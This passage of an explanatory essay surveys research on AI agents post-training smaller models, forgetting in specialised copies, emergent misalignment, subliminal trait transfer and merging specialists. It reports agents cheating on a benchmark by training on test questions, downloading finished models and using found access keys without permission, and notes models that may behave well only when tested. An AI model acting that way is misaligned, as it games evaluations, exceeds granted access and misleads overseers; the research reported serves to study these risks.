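Scores have risen quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, barely improved on the untrained models, and early in 2026 no agent consistently did better than a prompt with worked examples. Newer agents beat that prompt by a wide margin. Older and newer scores are not exactly comparable, because the benchmark's creators revised it in July 2026 to make cheating harder. Scores also depend on the set-up. GLM-5.2 without the workflow scored 31.7 in *TrainExplorer*, but 29.5 when Gao and colleagues ran it with different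 software and a less powerful chip.

The results behind this average vary widely by task. In function calling, models trained by GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94%, against 85% for the makers' assistant versions. In competition mathematics they scored 7.5% against 29%, and in creative writing 26% against 70%. Rank and colleagues found a similar pattern earlier. Gemma-3-4B scored 89% in function calling after GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained it, against 67% for Google's own assistant version.

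On one narrow task, the agent's ten hours of training on one chip beat Google's much longer training, which is a real advantage for specialists. But Google was training its model for conversation, reasoning, safety and many languages, while the agent was training for only one test. On most of the tests, the model makers' broad training produced much better models. That training can take thousands of GPU-hours, though, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of breadth from the effect of using more compute.

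Starting from base models also makes the gains look deeper than they are. According to Gao and colleagues, early improvements typically came from teaching a model to answer in the right format and to stop when it had finished. A leading generalist can already do both. Making it a better surgeon or patent lawyer is a different task, and PostTrainBench can't show how well an agent would do it. The benchmark also gives the agent a test to aim at and a program to score its progress, which many fields lack.

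Training can also make a model better at this job. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters, on their 1,240 recordings, and its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1 to 30.0. It improved the base model in 11 of the 28 cases before fine-tuning and in 26 afterwards. In the same set-up, GPT-5.5 scored 27.8 and GLM-5.2, a far larger model, scored 29.5. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored higher, at 36.4, though using a larger teacher model helped it in some runs. So a fairly small specialised copy matched some leading generalists at a complicated technical job, as Drexler would expect. But this depended on stronger models already existing, because the copy learned from recordings of them.

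None of these agents specialised a copy of itself. The base models had at most about 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the agents that trained them. Gao and colleagues say they haven't used their trained model to produce an improved successor. To do that, an agent would have to train a model as capable as itself, which would take far more computation than one chip can do in ten hours, and then judge work that might be better than its own.

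An agent that trains copies also needs supervision. Rank and colleagues caught agents training on the test questions, downloading a finished assistant model instead of training their own, and using access keys they had found to generate training data without permission. Such behaviour is easier to catch on PostTrainBench because the rules and the correct answers are known. A hospital that asked an agent for a better cardiology model might see only that the test scores had gone up.

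## What a specialised copy loses

A specialised copy can lose skills outside its field, behave differently from the original in unrelated matters, and build up facts and habits that other copies don't share. The first two changes usually come from training. Facts and habits can differ even between copies with identical weights, because each keeps its own notes.

A surgical copy can forget the law without weakening the escape argument, since a legal copy still knows it. But every copy needs some general skills, such as following instructions and refusing dangerous requests. Copies also have to keep much of their common knowledge to understand one another as well as Patel expects.

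### How training on one field damages others

A network uses many of the same weights for different skills, so adjusting them for one skill can damage another. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) measured it in four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one of three tasks: following detailed instructions, answering general-knowledge questions, or combining given numbers to reach a target. They then tested it on mathematics problems, two sets of safety tests and the other two tasks.

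In one version of the training, the model imitated correct answers from a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. In another, it trained by reinforcement learning, making five attempts at each problem. The table gives the results for the two larger models in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Model | Trained on | Gain from imitation | Loss elsewhere | Gain from reinforcement learning | Loss elsewhere |
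|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Number puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | General knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Number puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

After training to imitate solutions to the number puzzles, Llama was almost useless for conversation. On a test of ordinary requests, its answers beat GPT-4's answers 41.6% of the time before training and 0% of the time afterwards. After reinforcement learning on the same puzzles, they won 42.0% of the time.

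Chen and colleagues kept only correct answers, so wrong examples can't explain these losses. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) offers one explanation, based on a simplified mathematical model: imitation also teaches the style of the examples, and fitting that style can change answers the AI previously got right.

The lost skills may not be gone completely. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a little retraining or a well-chosen prompt can bring back abilities a model seemed to have forgotten. But someone has to notice that an ability is missing before they can restore it.

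### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Reinforcement learning works on answers that the model already gives. Suppose a model answers a chemistry question wrongly 60% of the time, correctly in plain words 30% of the time, and correctly in formal notation 10% of the time. Rewarding every correct answer equally should make both kinds of correct answer more likely in proportion, until the model uses plain words 75% of the time and formal notation 25%. A copy trained instead to imitate a textbook that always uses formal notation will end up using it every time, so it also answers correctly but has changed more from the original model.

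The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is one measure of this distance. If the original gives answer y with probability p(y) and the copy gives it with probability q(y), then

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) ln[q(y)/p(y)]

The sum runs over all answers and is zero when the two models behave identically. In the example, it is ln 2.5 (about 0.92) for reinforcement learning and ln 10 (about 2.30) for imitation. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that, under simplifying assumptions, of all the models that are always correct, reinforcement learning leads to the one with the smallest KL distance from the original.

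The researchers also trained dozens of copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, chemistry and the use of software tools, varying the training settings. Copies trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their other skills than copies trained by imitation that performed equally well on the new task. The same was true of a robot-control model trained to pick up a can.

Shenfeld and colleagues studied what predicts forgetting in a much smaller network that recognised handwritten digits and items of clothing. They trained it further only to tell even digits from odd ones, then tested it on clothing. Its KL distance from the original network on the *new* task, with p and q swapped in the formula, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the changes to the weights explained only 34% to 58%, depending on how they measured it. In the language models, KL distance explained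 71%.

The network forgot least when it imitated labels that Shenfeld and colleagues had chosen to be correct but as close as possible to its existing answers. So imitation doesn't have to cause more forgetting, if the examples suit the model. The researchers could find such examples because the task was simple. Finding them for surgery or law would be much harder.

Chen and colleagues doubt that distance alone explains forgetting. In their experiments, the correlation between the two was only 0.52. One Qwen model trained on general knowledge lost 14.0 points on other tasks after imitating its own earlier answers, but only 11.9 after imitating a larger model's, even though the larger model's answers moved it three times as far. The researchers attribute protection against forgetting mainly to training on fresh data from the model itself. Imitation caused little or no forgetting when the model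 wrote new examples at the start of each pass through the training problems and trained on the correct ones.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared the two methods on science questions and found that reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's internal circuits but learned the new task more slowly. *TSRL* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning also typically needs much more interaction data. Developers often save time by starting with imitation and then switching to reinforcement learning, but according to *TSRL*, the second stage may not fully restore what the first one erased.

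### Where reinforcement learning still forgets

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* that specialists trained on narrow mathematics tasks lost an average of 11.43 points on harder mathematics. Wu and colleagues found that training a model to follow instructions could make it worse at function calling. Both studies used reinforcement learning.

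The losses can also add up when one model learns several tasks in turn. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) took models that accept both pictures and text and trained them on medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent tests because a model may already have seen older ones, which would make forgetting look milder. With the most accurate of the standard reinforcement learning methods, a 4-billion-parameter model's average score fell from 70.1%, measured on each task straight after training on it, to 55.9% on the same tasks at the end of the sequence. With training by imitation, the average fell from 62.8% to 40.3%.

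A developer can avoid this by training a separate copy of the original for each task, as in the escape argument. But the problem returns if one model has to learn what all the copies have learned, or if a copy specialised in tax has to learn new rules every year.

In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the target skill was far from anything the model already did. This is a problem for specialised copies, because the most valuable ones may be those whose skills are farthest from the original's.

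Part of the protection may reflect how little new information reinforcement learning adds. In the Thinking Machines Lab experiment on adapters, 320,000 scored attempts supplied about 320,000 bits. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that a language model can typically store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which is at least 16 billion bits for a model with 8 billion parameters. A copy that has to memorise a country's statutes must take in much more information than a series of right-or-wrong scores can supply.

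Marek and colleagues tested what happens when a network has little spare capacity. They trained two versions of a 6-million-parameter model, one on 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter and the other on 17,000. They then taught both more Spanish, while penalising changes to what the models had learned before. The version with less training improved its Spanish without getting worse at English. The other got worse at English whenever its Spanish improved.

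Specialists built from small models trained on a great deal of text may be especially prone to forgetting, because these models are likely to have the least spare capacity.

### Narrow training can change conduct elsewhere

Hanson suspected that a copy's values might change along with its skills. The best-known evidence comes from Jan Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws that nobody had asked for. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

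*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) used the same training on GPT-4.1, with two controls. One control learned to write secure code. The other learned to write the same flawed code, but for users who asked for it for educational purposes. Both controls remained aligned, so the flaws alone don't explain the change. The model seems to have learned something more general from examples in which the programmer slips in flaws unasked.

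The change affected even the model's solutions to school mathematics problems. Cloud and colleagues had all three models write out solutions, then removed those with wrong answers or signs of misalignment. They discarded 56% of the misaligned model's solutions, 23% of the secure-code control's and 12% of the educational control's.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that later experiments found emergent misalignment in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations. An affected model may still refuse direct requests for harmful help, so a developer who checks only for refusals could miss the misalignment.

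In at least one model, the size of the adapter greatly affected how often narrow training led to misaligned answers. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on flawed code. With a rank-1 adapter, 15.8% of the 32-billion-parameter model's coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 3.1% at rank 64. A tiny adapter may have room only for a general change of character, while a larger one can learn the specific habit of writing flawed code. With larger adapters, the model did write more flawed code, but it also answered general questions with code, so the share of answers in prose fell from about 80% to 12%. Smaller models did not show the same effect of rank.

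The original model also matters. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment was much worse on some questions than on others, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict which ones. They also tried different training schedules, but none clearly made the model behave better while still teaching it the task equally well.

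The experiments used harmful examples on purpose, and the secure-code control stayed aligned, so they don't show that training a copy in surgery would make it malicious. The danger is that ordinary training data may contain a fault nobody has noticed. For example, a collection of insurers' letters might teach a copy insurance law and also teach it to mislead claimants.

### How traits pass between related copies

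A copy can also pick up a trait from training data that contains no visible trace of it, an effect Cloud and colleagues call *subliminal learning*. They told one instance of GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers, then trained another copy on 10,000 of these sequences. The training raised the rate at which the copy named the owl as its favourite animal from 12% to more than 60%. Number sequences from an instance without the instruction had no comparable effect.

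Misalignment spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues trained copies of GPT-4.1 on numbers from the version that had learned to write flawed code, after removing numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Almost 10% of these copies' answers to neutral questions were misaligned, compared with less than 1% for the controls. When they trained copies on the misaligned model's mathematics solutions instead, the rate was about 8%, even though they had kept only correct solutions that looked harmless.

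A network with two weights, a and b, shows how this can happen. Suppose its answer to a question about numbers is a + b, its answer to a question about owls is a, and both weights start at zero. Training the teacher to like owls raises a to 1, which also raises its number answer to 1. A student that also starts with both weights at zero then learns to imitate the teacher's number answer. Because a and b contribute equally to that answer, training raises each to one half. The student's owl answer therefore rises to one half, although the student was trained only on numbers.

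Cloud and colleagues prove a general version for a single small training step. If teacher and student start from the same weights, imitating the teacher on *any* data moves the student in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it. Real training takes many steps, so the proof doesn't guarantee that every trait will transfer.

The experiments consistently show that a shared starting point matters. Traits passed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly began from the same weights, but not reliably between models with different origins. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. Even when models share a base, the size of the effect depends on which base it is. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the original finding, but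 the effect was larger in Qwen than in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral.

Copies of one model share a base, so subliminal learning is a particular problem for the escape argument. If one copy in Patel's firm became misaligned, training the central model on that copy's work could spread the misalignment to every later copy, even if all of that work was correct. Separately built specialists would be much safer in this respect, unless their owners had all fine-tuned the same generalist.

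Copies that grade one another may also pass on traits. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student picked up a judge model's hidden trait even though it trained only on its own outputs, which the judge scored. A student may pick up a different trait from the one a developer is looking for. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 traits and found that related ones tend to transfer in clusters.

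Reading text appears to be safer for a model than training on it. When Cloud and colleagues put the same number sequences in a model's working memory instead of training it on them, its preferences didn't change. Copies that share written notes may therefore avoid passing on hidden traits, although a note can still contain a visible mistake or a bad instruction.

### Copies that diverge while they work

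Instances can diverge without further training. Suppose a hospital runs two instances from the same weights, one to schedule operations and one to order supplies. The scheduling instance records that a certain surgeon usually runs late. The ordering instance records that a supplier's "box" of gloves now holds 50 pairs, not 100. After a year, each has thousands of notes that the other lacks, and they may interpret "box" differently.

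If two instances separately settle 100 minor questions, such as how to abbreviate a drug's name, and have a 95% chance of agreeing on each, they will disagree on five on average. The chance that they agree on all 100 is only 0.6%. Most of these disagreements will do no harm, but using the same abbreviation for two different drugs could kill a patient.

Developers can inspect this drift more easily than a change in weights, because the notes are in words. They can also give all instances one shared set of notes where they need a common answer, such as on drug names. Someone still has to decide what belongs in the shared notes, and an instance may not identify its own convention as unusual. The experiments on forgetting and misalignment can't show how fast such differences build up, because they test models after training, not instances after months of separate work.

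If the developer also trains each instance on its own experience, the instances' weights start to differ too. Training every instance on the others' experience might keep them more alike, but Chen and colleagues conclude that a model preserves its existing skills better when it learns from its own outputs than from other agents' experience. A developer may therefore have to choose between keeping the instances alike and protecting their existing skills.

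### What the remedies give up

Removing an adapter restores the original model exactly, but the specialised copy can still forget or misbehave while the adapter is attached. In one test by Marek and colleagues, a model with an adapter learned less new mathematics than a fully fine-tuned one and forgot more. The test may have put the adapter at a disadvantage, however, because it used the same low learning rate for both models, and Thinking Machines Lab found that adapters work best at about ten times the rate that suits full fine-tuning.

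Another approach is to let the unchanged original give the final answer. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the specialised copy writes an answer, and the original reads it before writing its own. In two examples, the original paid less attention to the specialist's text when the question lay outside the specialist's field. The method requires running two models, and the original can use only the expertise that the specialist puts into words.

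Mixing old material into the training can prevent much of the forgetting. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes training Jupiter-N, a model based on Nemotron 3 Super, on a mix of new examples, some of the base model's original training data, and text that the base model had generated. Marek and colleagues found that a model's own text can replace the original data, which developers often don't have. They taught a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, and penalised changes in its predictions on text it had generated beforehand. This almost eliminated forgetting on tests of science and general knowledge.

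Including the old material takes extra computation at each training step, though Marek and colleagues found that it also allows a higher learning rate and so can shorten training overall. The method can't give a small model capacity it lacks, and tests of general knowledge don't show whether it preserves a model's values.

A penalty on distance works only if it measures the right distance. Luo and colleagues prove that the change in a model's average score on an old task is at most

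B√(HD/2)

Here B is the difference between the best and worst possible scores, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average KL distance per token between the old and new models *on the old task*. If scores run from 0 to 1 and answers have at most 100 tokens, keeping D at 0.0002 limits the loss to 10 percentage points. With answers of up to 10,000 tokens, D must be a hundred times smaller for the same guarantee.

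The penalty developers commonly use in reinforcement learning measures distance on the new task instead. In the experiments of Luo and colleagues, it consistently reduced learning and didn't reliably prevent forgetting. They got better results by penalising changes to the weights that had moved most during earlier tasks. This raised the 4-billion-parameter model's final average from 55.9% to 67.3% and hardly affected how well it learned each new task. But the set of protected weights grows with every task, so the method may not work as well for fifty tasks as it did for five.

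Testing a copy before use takes time and can miss rare faults. Cloud and colleagues asked each model each of eight neutral questions 200 times, for 1,600 answers. If a copy misbehaved independently in one answer out of every thousand, such a test would have a 20% chance of finding no bad answers. The same copy would give about a thousand bad answers to a million users who each asked one question. A model may also behave well only when it is being tested, which is one reason Cloud and colleagues recommend tracking where models and their training data come from.

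Restarting a specialised copy from a saved state, as Shulman proposed for emulations, removes drift but also discards whatever the copy has learned since the save. If a copy specialised in law takes two weeks to learn a client's affairs and its owner restores it every month, it spends about half its time relearning them.

Human specialists drift too. A surgeon forgets much of what she learned about skin diseases as a student, picks up her department's habits and may come to favour surgery too often. Nobody can restore her to how she was when she qualified, or consult her as she was then. A developer who still has the original model can return to it or compare its answers with the specialised copy's. But a fault in a saved copy will appear in every instance that starts from it, whereas surgeons who train in different hospitals tend to pick up different faults.

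## Whether specialised skills can be merged back into one model

Patel's central model sends out specialised copies of itself and takes back what they learn. AI companies already do something similar when they train several copies of one base model, each in a different field, and then merge the copies' skills into the single model they release.

### Models built from specialised copies

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that has 309 billion parameters and uses 15 billion of them for each token. Xiaomi first trained the model to imitate good answers in many fields. It then trained separate copies for search, programming, other uses of tools, mathematics, general reasoning and safety. The programming copy practised on about 120,000 tasks. Xiaomi then distilled the copies into one student model to avoid what it calls the "see-saw" effect, in which training one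 skill makes another worse.

DeepSeek (2026) followed the same plan for DeepSeek-V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek trained separate experts in fields such as mathematics, programming, agent tasks and following instructions, each first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. It then distilled them all into one model.

The Korean company Upstage used twelve specialist models to build Solar Open 2, which has 250 billion parameters. According to Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), three specialised in reasoning (mathematics, science and code) and five in tool use, including search and office tasks. The other four learned to follow instructions, suit human preferences, behave safely and recognise when not to answer. So a developer can train even safety separately and merge it with the other skills.

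These companies specialise copies during training but release a generalist. They could have released a group of specialists instead, but Upstage says that a specialist is "neither balanced nor deployable alone". Someone who asks for a spreadsheet, a short program and an explanation in one conversation would need several specialists and something to choose between them.

### Adding up the changes to the weights

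The cheapest way to merge copies is to work on their weights directly. Let θ₀ be the weights of the base model and θᵢ those of specialist i. Subtracting one from the other gives the change that specialist training made, τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀, which researchers call a *task vector*. The merged model is

θ = θ₀ + λΣτᵢ

The sum runs over all the specialists, and λ sets how much of each change to keep.

Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.54 in the mathematics copy and 0.52 in the science copy. The changes add up to 0.06, so with λ at 0.6 the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.06 = 0.536. If a third copy, trained to follow instructions, had lowered the same weight by 0.05, it would cancel most of the increase from the other two. The changes would then add up to only 0.01, and the merged weight would be 0.506.

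The calculation takes minutes and needs no training data. But the copies must come from the same base model, because the weight in a given position may serve different functions in two models trained separately.

The choice of λ matters a lot. Wu and colleagues merged their five specialists, trained in mathematics, science, programming, following instructions and using office tools. Averaging the five changes, which is the same as setting λ to one fifth, raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score on eight tests only from 42.0 to 43.9. A λ of 0.6 raised it to 53.7, so Patel was right to expect better methods than averaging.

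Higher values of λ raised accuracy further, but adding up changes can evidently also override a behaviour that nobody meant to change. Wu and colleagues had switched off the mode in which the 8-billion-parameter model writes out its reasoning before it answers. As λ rose from 0.3 to 1, the share of answers that contained written-out reasoning anyway rose from almost none to about two thirds, and the average answer grew from about 2,000 tokens to more than 7,300. Wu and colleagues settled on 0.6 to keep this from distorting the comparison.

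### Specialists as teachers

Developers can also merge copies by distillation, which trains one student model to imitate the specialists' answers. But those answers contain few of the mistakes the student itself makes, so the student doesn't learn how to recover from them.

*Multi-teacher on-policy distillation*, which all three companies use, avoids this by having the student write the answers. If the question is about mathematics, the mathematics specialist then calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token in the student's answer. Suppose the student chose a token it had given a probability of 50%, and the specialist gives that token 80%. The logarithm of the ratio, ln(0.8/0.5), is about 0.47, which is positive, so training makes the token more likely. If the student had given the token 20% and the specialist only 2%, the logarithm would be about −2.30, and training would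 make the token much less likely.

The goal is to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure of distance that helps to predict forgetting. Let q be the student, pᵢ the specialist for the question's field, and sₜ the question together with everything the student has written before token t. The quantity to minimise is

L = E[Σₜ KL(q(·|sₜ) ‖ pᵢ(·|sₜ))]

E is the average over questions and the student's own answers. Researchers call this the *reverse* KL divergence because it weights each possible token by the student's probability rather than the teacher's.

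The direction of the divergence affects what the student learns. Suppose a specialist uses two good methods equally often. A student that always uses one of them has a divergence of only ln 2, about 0.69. A student that always uses a method the specialist chooses 1% of the time has a divergence of ln 100, about 4.6. Training therefore penalises the student much more for doing things the specialist would almost never do than for ignoring some of the specialist's good methods.

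The student learns quickly because a specialist scores every token of an answer, whereas a verifier usually gives one score for the whole answer. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the student made at least 70% of its total gain in the first 100 of 300 training steps.

This objective doesn't reward the student for outperforming its teachers, so Xiaomi adds a second term that rewards answers a verifier scores highly. Upstage leaves this term out because comparing scores requires several attempts at each question, whereas making one attempt lets the same computation cover more questions. Omitting the term also keeps the student from learning to exploit faults in a verifier. Upstage argues that its specialists already learned from verifiers, so their probabilities reflect what the verifiers reward. It accepts that the student will probably match the specialists at best.

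### How much of each specialist survives

Xiaomi compared MiMo-V2-Flash with its best teacher on twelve tests. On seven of them, the best teacher was a specialist.

| Test | Student before distillation | Best specialist | Student afterwards | Difference from specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 | +0.2 |
| HMMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 | +1.8 |
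| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 | +0.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 | −0.8 |
| Tau2-Bench (customer service with tools) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 | +0.7 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecoms part | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 | +0.3 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 | −6.3 |

On the other five tests, no specialist beat the student's score from before distillation, so the student counted as its own best teacher. After distillation, its scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by less than a point. It gained 4.1 points on difficult requests from users but lost 3.9 on creative writing. On ten of the twelve tests, the student beat its best teacher or came within a point of it.

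Most of its leads are too small to mean much. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. But a tie is enough to support the argument that an AI can escape the tradeoff, because it means one model can hold what several specialists learned separately.

The clearest failure is on BrowseComp, where the specialist had gained 9.2 points and the student kept only 2.9 of them. This contradicts Xiaomi's claim that its method preserves the strongest teacher's performance "across all domains". One possible reason, which a single test can't confirm, is that this specialist had learned by imitation, while the other six in the table had learned by reinforcement learning. Imitation tends to move a copy further from the original, so the student may never try the specialist's way of searching, and then the specialist never gets to score it.

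The creative writing result is worrying for another reason. No specialist was better at creative writing than the student, yet the student got worse at it while learning other things. So distillation can itself cause a see-saw effect, and here it did so in a field with no reliable verifier.

### Specialists compared with joint training

A developer could also skip the specialists and train one model in every field. Wu and colleagues compared this with weight merging and distillation, using the same base models and problem sets. For joint training, they mixed the five sets and ran reinforcement learning once, with a quarter of the problems from mathematics and 19% from instruction following. The table gives results for the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. In the second row, each specialist is tested only in its own field.

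| Method | Mathematics, 4B | Mathematics, 8B | Instructions, 4B | Instructions, 8B | All eight tests, 4B | All eight tests, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.1 | 19.0 | 30.3 | 25.9 | 57.0 | 42.0 |
| Five specialists | 52.3 | 39.2 | 49.0 | 42.8 | 63.9 | 53.8 |
| Weight merging | 54.9 | 41.4 | 41.0 | 37.0 | 63.7 | 53.7 |
| Distillation | 51.2 | 37.1 | 47.3 | 42.8 | 63.3 | 53.2 |
| Joint training | 53.0 | 45.7 | 39.8 | 37.9 | 62.3 | 54.6 |

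At both sizes, the three single models' averages are within 1.4 points of each other and within 1.6 points of the specialists' average. A single network with 4 billion parameters did almost as well as five networks of that size that each learned only one field. Breadth reduced depth very little here, and the merged model was better at mathematics than the mathematics specialist.

Results vary more between fields than the averages show. Training in mathematics, science or programming mostly improves performance in the other two. Training the smaller model in mathematics raised its science score by 4.6 points, almost as much as the 5.0 points it gained from training in science. Instruction following does not benefit in this way from training in other fields. The weight-merged model kept about 60% of the specialist's gain in instruction following, as expected if each specialist contributes 60%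 of its change and the others add nothing useful. Distillation kept 91% of the gain in the smaller model and all of it in the larger one.

Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in the weights. They measured the cosine similarity between task vectors, which is 1 if two changes point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. In a middle layer, the similarity between mathematics and science was 0.022 in the smaller model and 0.051 in the larger one. Two random directions in a layer with 100 million weights would typically have a similarity of about 0.0001, so these values are small but well above chance. Every pair that included instruction following or office tools had a similarity between −0.0023 and 0.0023. A developer might therefore be able to predict from the weights which specialists will merge well.

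In joint training, a model's progress in a field unrelated to the others depends on how many problems from that field it is trained on. Instruction following would probably have improved more with a larger share of the training problems. Mathematics needed fewer problems because training on the other fields also helped it. The larger jointly trained model beat the mathematics specialist by 6.5 points on AIME 2025 after training on about 26,000 mathematics prompts, compared with the specialist's 38,000.

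### Why train specialists if joint training is cheaper?

Training the five specialists took 5,220 GPU-hours for the smaller model and 4,670 for the larger one. Merging their weights added almost nothing, and distilling them added 741 and 899 hours. Joint training took 3,042 and 3,138 hours, or 58% and 67% of the specialists' training time. On this evidence, joint training is the better choice for a developer who wants one model and has no specialists yet.

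If the developer keeps improving one field at a time, the specialist route for the smaller model would begin to take fewer total hours than joint training at the third update. An average specialist took 1,044 hours to train. Replacing it and repeating the distillation would take 1,785 hours, whereas repeating the joint training would take 3,042. This assumes that joint training has to start again each time. Continuing from the previous model might take fewer hours, but it would risk the forgetting that comes with learning tasks in turn.

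Specialists also let separate teams work at the same time, each with its own training settings. Xiaomi presents this as a main advantage, because it can add a new teacher without rebuilding the whole process. The companies' use of specialists may therefore be better evidence of how they organise their work than of what one network can learn.

### More reliable answers, but no new ones

Specialist training and merging may make a model more reliable without helping it solve problems it couldn't already solve. Wu and colleagues tested this with the smaller model on two years of AIME problems, counting a problem as solved if any of k attempts was correct. With one attempt, the specialist and the three single models beat the base model by 4.5 to 6.9 points. The single models' lead shrank as k rose, and with 32 attempts none of them did measurably better than the base model.

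Getting the right answer at the first attempt is still valuable, because a person who receives 32 different answers needs a way to tell which is right, and in law or medicine there may not be one. But the result weakens the idea that specialised copies can learn to do things the original could never have done, and that these skills can then be merged back into it.

The test covered one field, one model size and 60 problems. Its specialists were trained by reinforcement learning, which mainly strengthens what a model already does some of the time. A copy that had learned new facts might have more to add when merged back. Wu and colleagues cite evidence from other work that distillation can give a student model abilities that only its teacher had.

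They also ran the larger model with its reasoning mode off, which makes its gains in mathematics look more impressive than they are. It scored 19% on AIME 2025 before further training and 45.7% after joint training. Wang and colleagues ran the same base model with reasoning on, and it scored about 66% with no further training. Much of the improvement may therefore be an ability the model already had with reasoning on.

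### Tasks that need two skills at once

A merged model could use several skills together without the handovers that the microprocessor's three designers needed, but only if it can combine skills that came from different specialists.

Wang and colleagues used distillation to teach two skills to each of several student models with 8 billion parameters, then gave the students tasks that needed both skills. The students reached about 96% of their teachers' scores on tests of the separate skills, but scored 18% to 24% below the best teacher on the combined tasks.

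One experiment tried to combine programming and reading long documents in a single student model. The student's score rose from 40.5% to 53.7% on long documents and from 92.7% to 96.3% on short programming problems. But it stayed at 44% on questions about long collections of code, where its two teachers scored 50% and 58%. Joint training did only slightly better than the student, at 46%.

The other combinations gave mixed results. After training in programming and tool use, the student could repair 8.1% of real software faults, up from 6.6%, while the teacher managed 9.8%. Training in mathematics and long documents raised the score on one combined test from 55.4% to 60.6% but lowered it on another from 50.9% to 49.8%.

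The gap of 18% to 24% probably exaggerates the problem for copies. The teachers in these experiments had 30 to 32 billion parameters and were not specialised copies of the student's base model. They were about four times as large as the student, and their size alone may make them better at combining skills. It is fairer to compare the student with its own starting point. By that measure, the combined scores rose in two tests, fell in one and stayed the same in one. These tests may also be small. The scores on long code are all even percentages, as they would be if the test had 50 questions, and the difference between 44% and 46% would then be one question.

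A smaller experiment in the same paper did use copies of one base model, a tiny network that had to apply arithmetic rules such as "multiply by 3, add 2 and keep the remainder" to a limited range of numbers. Wang and colleagues taught one copy a new rule A and another a new rule B, then distilled both into a third copy. They never showed any of the three A followed by B, or B followed by A.

The specialists got only 1% to 2% of those combinations right, but the distilled student got 78% of one kind and 74% of the other. So merging can produce an ability that none of the specialists had. A network trained jointly on both rules got 93% and 90%, and one that practised the combinations directly got them all right. But the training included some examples that joined A or B to older rules, which may have taught the network to chain rules. A surgical copy and a legal copy would need similar practice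 in joining their skills to others.

### Remedies for what distillation loses

A student can also do well on problems like those it practised and get worse at harder ones. Wang and colleagues distilled mathematics specialists into copies of the base model they came from. The students reached 97% of the specialists' scores on easier tests, but on competition problems they fell an average of 8.6 points below the base model. The specialists had fallen further, so distillation undid about a quarter of their forgetting. A student merged from two or three specialists fell 11.2 points below the base model, compared with 15.7 points for joint training.

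A stronger teacher did not solve the problem by itself. With a 32-billion-parameter teacher that was also better at the competition problems, the student still scored 3 points lower on them than it had at the start. It was trained on too narrow a set of questions to learn the teacher's skills.

Using more varied practice problems helped much more. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the larger teacher but replaced a tenth of the school-level problems with more varied ones. The student then beat the base model on all five mathematics tests, and on one of them it solved every problem, while its teacher solved 95%.

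They tried two other remedies on students of ordinary specialists:

- **Replay.** The student also practised on programming questions, with the original base model as the teacher. This raised its score on AIME 2025 from 60.8% to 67.5%, slightly above the base model's, and lowered its score on school-level problems by only 0.18 points. It improved five of the eight scores outside the student's field.
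- **Editing the weights.** The researchers compared the student's changes with the specialist's and removed part of the mismatch from the student's weights. This raised the AIME score to 65.0%, just below the base model's.

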